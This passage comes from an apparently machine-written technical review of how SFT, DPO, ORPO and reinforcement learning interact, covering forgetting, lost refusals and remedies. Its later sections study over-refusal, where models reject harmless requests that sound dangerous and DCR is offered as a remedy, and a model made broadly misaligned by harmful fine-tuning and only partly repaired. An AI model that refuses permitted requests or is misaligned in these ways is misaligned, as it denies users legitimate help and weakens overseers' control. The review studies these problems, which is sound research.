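As a counterintuitive remedy, Ren and Sutherland proposed running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so the later push against them should take less probability from other responses. In the four-token example, suppose SFT first raises the fourth token from 0.01 to 0.20 and lowers the others in proportion. One step against the fourth token then reduces the second token's probability by 13% instead of 30%.

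In their experiment, other responses did lose probability more slowly during DPO, and the model's top choices gained less. To test whether this improved the replies, they applied the same DPO training to the two models from their earlier comparison, one trained with ordinary SFT and one with this extended version, and had ChatGPT and Claude 3 judge the replies again. The table shows the share of comparisons that the extended version won.

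| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Both judges rated the extended version higher after DPO, but they differed by almost 14 points on how far ahead it was after two epochs. The models were small and the rejected responses were mostly reasonable, so the result may not carry over to other data.

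Given this result, a moderate rise in the probability of rejected responses during ordinary SFT may be useful if DPO follows, because DPO can lower the probability of an already likely response with less damage to other responses. If the rejected responses are dangerous, however, the developer would be relying on DPO to undo training that had directly taught the model to write them.

### Correcting for curvature

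Luo and colleagues change how each training step updates the model. Using the same simple classifier as Ren and Sutherland, they show that training to lower a token's probability makes prediction errors grow fastest in directions of high curvature, where the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move. This growth, they show, causes the squeezing effect.

The logits-SAM method first moves the parameters of the model's last layer slightly in the direction that increases the loss most. It then computes the gradient at that shifted point and uses it to update the original parameters. This gradient contains a correction for curvature. With the correction's coefficient set to 0.5 for illustration, the four tokens in the example would end at probabilities of about 0.788, 0.150, 0.060 and 0.002. The second token still loses probability, but less than it would without the correction.

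In a run with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, the correction made the chosen responses more probable and kept the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. The rejected responses also lost probability more slowly. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the resulting summaries beat those of the starting model in 89.6% of comparisons, compared with 84.2% for plain DPO. On HH-RLHF, the corresponding win rates were 72.3% and 70.5%. The correction adds 2% to 3% to training time.

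A shift 100 times larger than the best setting lowered the HH-RLHF figure to 65.5%, below that of plain DPO. The reported results use the best of three settings, so the smaller gains may be partly luck.

Luo and colleagues also combined the correction with CHES filtering in their version of the refusal experiment, where they removed half of the pairs.

| Gemma-2B-IT | Refusal rate, training requests | Refusal rate, held-out requests |
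|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both remedies | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The percentages for held-out requests are consistent with a test set of 65 requests, on which plain DPO lost one refusal and logits-SAM gained two. Those differences could easily be chance. The combination gained ten refusals, which is better evidence that the two remedies complement each other. Removing half of the pairs was enough here, whereas Razin and colleagues had to remove at least 85%, probably because plain DPO did much less damage in this setup.

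### Does ORPO avoid displacement?

Razin and colleagues left testing ORPO to future work. Their analysis of losses with an SFT term suggests that ORPO should cause less displacement, since its SFT term pushes the chosen response's probability up at every step. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly argues that this term keeps probability from moving away from the responses in the dataset, but does not support the argument with a measurement of displacement.

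Later comparisons have added little. In Cho and colleagues' instruction test with the small Qwen model, ORPO scored 25.8, DPO scored 25.3, and DPO with an NLL term scored 26.0. They tracked the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses for the other methods but not for ORPO.

The most direct evidence therefore comes from the Mistral 7B runs by Hong and colleagues, in which displacement occurred only at the highest of the three λ settings. No one appears to have repeated the refusal experiment with ORPO, which would show whether training on pairs in which both responses are refusals also makes the model comply more often.

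## Should preference training follow fine-tuning, be mixed into it, or be replaced by something else?

Developers who want the benefits of SFT without its side effects can train on preferences afterwards, combine the two kinds of training, or change SFT itself. The best choice depends on what they want to protect. Preference training can make a known kind of bad answer less likely, but there is little evidence that it preserves skills or refusals from earlier training.

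| Approach | What it needs | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then preference training | Preference pairs and, for DPO, a reference model | Known kinds of bad answer | Can weaken what SFT taught |
| Joint training | Both datasets at once | Balance between two goals | Extra compute, unless steps alternate |
| Refusals added to task data | Harmful requests with safe replies | Refusals | Refusing harmless requests |
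| Limit on drift | A copy of the starting model | Older skills and refusals | Less learning of the new task |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | Sampling and a way to score answers | Older skills | Compute and less varied answers |
| Repair afterwards | Examples of good behavior | Part of what the model lost | Often incomplete |

### Why SFT usually comes first

Preference training and reinforcement learning both work best on a model that already gives reasonable answers. DPO does little about faults its pairs don't cover, such as the one on the second question in the earlier example. Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model samples. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is about 0.8%. If SFT raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to about 57%.

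Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) saw this with Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen little mathematics in pretraining, in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. After SFT on worked solutions, reinforcement learning started with a training reward of about 60%. Methods that mixed SFT and reinforcement learning from the start began near zero and improved slowly.

The reverse order can hurt performance considerably. In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems in several ways and averaged its scores on five math benchmarks.

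| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| SFT | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a limit on drift | 38.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5% |

SFT erased 12 of the 15 points the model had gained from reinforcement learning. If SFT had only overwritten those gains, the model should have ended near 47%, the score SFT reaches from the original model. It ended about 10 points lower, so reinforcement learning must also have made the model harder to train, at least with these settings.

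Fu and colleagues explain this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning left the model with very low entropy. When SFT then trained it on another model's solutions, its entropy rose sharply as its scores fell, and it soon stopped adapting. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers rather than using preference pairs, so these results only suggest what would happen if SFT followed DPO.

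### How one stage undoes another

The loss of refusals after task fine-tuning shows that SFT can undo earlier safety training. Preference training can also damage what a model learned earlier. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, the model got worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI then added a term that rewarded the model for giving ordinary pretraining text a high probability. This was an early use of mixed objectives in preference training, since each update served both the original reward and the new term.

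In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that doing fine-tuning and preference training in sequence causes forgetting. While the model trains on one dataset, the loss doesn't reward it for doing well on the other. They also argue that keeping the model close to a reference model can't fully prevent forgetting, because the two datasets contain different text.

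Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the SFT loss is θ², and the preference loss is (θ − 1)². The average of the two losses is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If the model trains on the SFT loss and then on the preference loss until each stops improving, it ends at θ = 1, where the average is 0.5. Longer training doesn't help, because the second stage only moves θ closer to 1, where the preference loss is lowest. Alternating between the losses at every small step keeps θ near 0.5.

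Fernando and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified language model with fixed features, like one in which only the last layer is trained. For some datasets, training in sequence stays a fixed distance from the best compromise, no matter how long each stage lasts. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, which is the order when someone fine-tunes an aligned model. It only shows that such datasets exist, not how large the problem is for a particular pair of datasets. If one setting of the parameters keeps both losses low, the order may matter much less.

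The obvious alternative is to minimize a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses. The paper reports that computing both at every step made training more than 50% slower in its tests, so it proposes two methods that need less computation. ALRIGHT picks one loss at random for each step, DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. The average update is the same as with the weighted sum, and the paper proves that the gap to the best compromise shrinks towards zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is from its best achievable value, weights the two gaps and trains on the loss with the larger weighted gap. Finding those best values in advance requires extra training runs.

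The experiments trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, using HH-RLHF for DPO and instruction answers written by GPT-4 for SFT. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's replies with replies from the HH-RLHF test set. Each table cell gives results with 25%, 50% and 75% of the weight or training time on DPO.

| Method | Win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO in sequence | 57.2% / 65.6% / 59.4% | 73.2% / 72.8% / 72.7% |
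| Weighted sum | 81.9% / 84.2% / 88.4% | 73.5% / 73.4% / 72.3% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% / 85.8% / 87.3% | 74.7% / 72.7% / 75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% / 86.1% / 83.8% | 72.4% / 73.4% / 74.2% |

All three joint methods raised the win rate by about 19 to 31 points. The effect on general knowledge is much less clear. Two of the six MMLU scores are below those for sequential training, and the largest gain is less than 3 points, although Fernando and colleagues write that their two methods consistently beat the others on MMLU.

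Forgetting may not explain all of the difference in win rates. With sequential training, the win rate fell from 65.6% to 59.4% when the share of DPO rose from 50% to 75%. More DPO and less SFT should have helped on this test in either order, so some of the difference could come from how well the settings suited each run.

ORPO also trains on both goals at once, but it takes the SFT answers and the preference pairs from the same dataset, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT can use separate datasets. *Forgetting* (2025) uses no preference labels. It modifies SFT with a forgetting mechanism, inspired by preference training, to limit the harm from low-quality data.

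Another remedy is to average the parameters of the models from before and after preference training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists this as a known remedy but reports that merging two models did not reduce forgetting in its own test.

Broader training data does not reliably limit forgetting either. *CapTrack* (2026) compares legal training data with general instruction and preference data of the same size, and finds no consistent advantage for the general data. The general data made models slightly worse at following instructions but better at keeping to a required output format.

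### One stage or two for mathematical reasoning

Fu and colleagues designed SRFT (supervised reinforcement fine-tuning) to avoid separate stages. At each step, the model trains on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and on its own attempts at the same problems. The loss raises the probability of the worked solutions and the model's correct attempts, and lowers the probability of its wrong attempts. The wrong attempts serve as rejected responses that the model generates itself during training.

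The entropy *H* sets two of the weights:

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{correct}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

When the model's entropy is 0.2, the SFT term has a weight of 0.41 and the model's own correct attempts have a weight of 0.12. When the entropy is 1, the weights are 0.18 and 0.27. A less certain model therefore learns less from the worked solutions and more from its own correct attempts, which should prevent sudden shifts towards another model's style. The worked solutions also count as high-scoring attempts in a separate reinforcement learning term.

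SRFT scored 59.5% on the five math benchmarks, compared with 54.5% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The abstract and another table give 59.1% because they use a lower score on one of the benchmarks. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered the score by 4.0 points, and fixing the weight on correct attempts lowered it by 2.9.

The two-stage result in this comparison looks suspicious because reinforcement learning added only 0.2 points to an SFT score of 54.3%, but it added 5.2 points in the same paper's test of training order.

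Limozin and colleagues found that several papers had compared such methods with weakened SFT. Two programming errors caused much of this weakness. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into parts and adds up their gradients. In some configurations, the widely used DeepSpeed library passed on only the first part's gradients. OpenRLHF, another program, averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to tokens in parts with few response tokens. Fixing both errors raised the average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0% across six benchmarks.

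SRFT's comparison had a different weakness. Its SFT stage used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size of other papers. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3% with SRFT's settings and 53.8% with the other papers' settings.

| Method (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Six math benchmarks | Three benchmarks outside math |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0% | 59.9% |
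| SRFT, as reported | 53.2% | 62.5% |

The corrected two-stage method scored higher at math, but SRFT still scored higher outside math. Limozin and colleagues did not run SRFT themselves, so the comparison combines scores from different groups, which may have run the tests differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage method scored 43.7%, about twice the 21.5% of the best mixed method with published results. On the Qwen model, the two-stage method beat the mixed methods at math even with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, while using less compute.

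These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Fernando and colleagues. In the math experiments, both stages used the same problems and trained the model toward correct answers, so the second was unlikely to undo the first. Fernando and colleagues used two datasets that encouraged different behavior. Joint training is probably most useful when the two training goals compete. A developer who runs SFT on the chosen responses from a preference dataset and then DPO on the same dataset has less to gain from it.

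### Adding refusals to the training data

Developers can also include harmful requests paired with safe refusals in the SFT data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small share of these examples is often enough. When refusals made up about 5% of the training data, models replied safely to about 95% of harmful requests, usually without losing general ability.

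Lu and colleagues repeated this with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B replied safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for about three quarters. But the models also over-refused, rejecting more than 20% of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

These models had only been through pretraining, so the experiment measured how many examples it takes to teach refusals. Keeping or restoring refusals a model has already learned may take far fewer, judging by the ten safe examples in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

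Over-refusal has a similar cause to the rise in rejected responses. Training a model to refuse one request also raises the probability that it refuses similar ones, including those it should answer. Lu and colleagues estimated the similarity term *K* for the first token of the reply and found that it was high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and that it stayed fairly stable throughout training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% for ordinary requests during the early and middle parts of training, though the model still answered them.

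A natural fix is to add harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with normal answers, to the SFT data. Lu and colleagues tried this with 250 requests and used the same requests in a new method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR).

DCR adds a short stage before ordinary SFT with refusals. The model reads those 250 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones, and the loss pulls together its internal states at a middle layer for requests of the same kind and pushes apart those for different kinds. The push is strongest on the pairs that the model confuses most. If the two kinds of request have become less similar inside the model, learning to refuse harmful requests should affect its responses to harmless ones less.

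The next table uses OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that sound dangerous and were not in the training data. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose the model's replies over those from ordinary SFT with refusals.

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | MMLU score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT with refusals | 34% | 95% | 71% | 50.0% |
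| The same, plus harmless requests | 53% | 95% | 72% | 49.9% |
| DCR, then SFT with refusals | 71% | 94% | 70% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT with refusals | 59% | 93% | 61% | 50.0% |
| The same, plus harmless requests | 59% | 91% | 60% | 49.7% |
| DCR, then SFT with refusals | 85% | 91% | 59% | 46.0% |

DCR greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, but it made the replies somewhat worse. Llama also lost about 6 points on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Part of DCR's advantage over adding harmless requests to SFT could come from 500 harmful requests that the SFT runs didn't use. Qwen2.5-7B answered 93% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 66%, but DCR had trained it on those same requests.

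DCR compares two kinds of request, whereas a preference loss compares two answers to one request, so DCR doesn't need examples of bad answers. Comparing requests suits over-refusal well, because the same refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers who don't know which skills or refusals are at risk can instead limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. One common method is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which Kaplan and colleagues used successfully to protect known facts. The penalty requires only a copy of the starting model, not preference pairs or safety examples.

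A limit that is too strong stops the model from learning the task. When Fu and colleagues added a KL constraint to SFT on the worked solutions, the average math score dropped from 54.3% to 38.2%, and the score outside math dropped from 49.2% to 28.6%. A weaker constraint might have lowered the scores less, but these results show that staying close to the starting model isn't useful in itself if that model does poorly.

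A narrower limit mainly protects the opening of each reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes a loss that trains less strongly on a token as it becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. This weakening happens much sooner for the first few tokens than for later ones. The model can therefore learn the content of the new answers while keeping most of its original tendency to begin replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

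The narrower limit should interfere little with fine-tuning when the new answers open in ways the model already uses, but it could interfere more if every answer must start with an unfamiliar label or code. It also doesn't guarantee that the rest of a reply will be safe, since some replies in Guo and colleagues' tests were unsafe even after a fixed apology.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

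On-policy reinforcement learning may limit drift without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They tested older abilities with six benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task.

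For the same improvement on the new task, scores on the older benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT, especially in math. The reward contained no KL penalty, so an explicit limit on drift from the original model can't explain the difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 40% of the time, correctly in a second style 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise, and that both correct styles earn the same reward. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, the model ends at 80% and 20%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.69. SFT on examples that all use the second style would push that style towards 100%. At 100%, the model would also always be correct,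 but its divergence from the original would be 2.30.

To test this in a simpler setting, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the figure was 71%. Changes in the parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

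In the small network, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original predictions. The choice of training answers therefore matters more to forgetting than the training method does.

Another experiment tested whether the benefit comes from pushing down wrong answers. It compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

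| Method | Source of answers | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| Training on the model's correct answers | The current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Fixed dataset | No | High |
| SimPO | Fixed datasets, with wrong answers from another model | Yes | High |

In this experiment, using on-policy answers preserved older skills, but using rejected answers did not. A preference loss on a fixed dataset can therefore lower the probability of bad answers and still cause as much forgetting as SFT. The experiment used SimPO, which has no reference model, so the result may not apply to DPO, which has one. It also covered only one task and one small model.

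A developer could get much of the benefit of preference training by repeatedly sampling answers from the model, keeping the correct ones and training on them. This fits the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, in which a model trained on its own answers was far less harmful than one trained on answers from a dataset.

But the six benchmarks don't measure whether models refuse harmful requests, so a model could keep its MMLU score and still become less safe. Sampling the preference data from the model itself doesn't guarantee safety either. Razin and colleagues used the model's own replies in their refusal experiment, and DPO still made the model refuse less often.

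On-policy training also has drawbacks. The model has to generate new answers throughout training, and someone needs a reliable way to score them, which is much easier for math than for advice to a nervous speaker. The answers also tend to become less varied. Tomihari's explanation is that the model mostly samples tokens that already have a high probability, and rewarding them raises it further. Because different contexts have similar features, this increase spreads between them and makes the model more confident in general.

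### Repairing a model after the damage

If fine-tuning has already damaged a model, developers can train it again on good answers. Gulati and Raval tried this with a Gemma3-4B model that had become broadly misaligned after training on racist answers about faces. They assumed that the person repairing the model wouldn't know what the harmful data contained, so they used about 2,000 harmless examples on an unrelated subject.

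| Model | Misalignment score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 70.7 |
| After further training on harmless examples | 40.8 |
| With the best steering setting | 50.4 |

The further training reversed only about 43% of the increase. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged. It calculates the average difference between the internal states of the damaged and original models, then subtracts a multiple of that difference from the damaged model's states as it generates text. The result depended heavily on the layer. At the strength that gave the best score in one layer, steering in another layer left the score at 69.1.

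By contrast, ten safe examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' model. But Gulati and Raval were repairing emergent misalignment with data unrelated to its source, and the two experiments used different models and measures, so the size of the difference means little.

Neither experiment compares SFT with preference training as a way to repair a damaged model. Preference training could have an advantage, because a damaged model already gives its bad answers a fairly high probability, which should limit the squeezing effect.

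A fair test would train two copies of the same damaged model, one with SFT on a set of good answers and the other with DPO on the same answers, each paired with a bad reply sampled from the damaged model. Researchers would then sample both models on unrelated questions, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last group matters because a model that refuses everything would look fully repaired if tested only on harmful requests.
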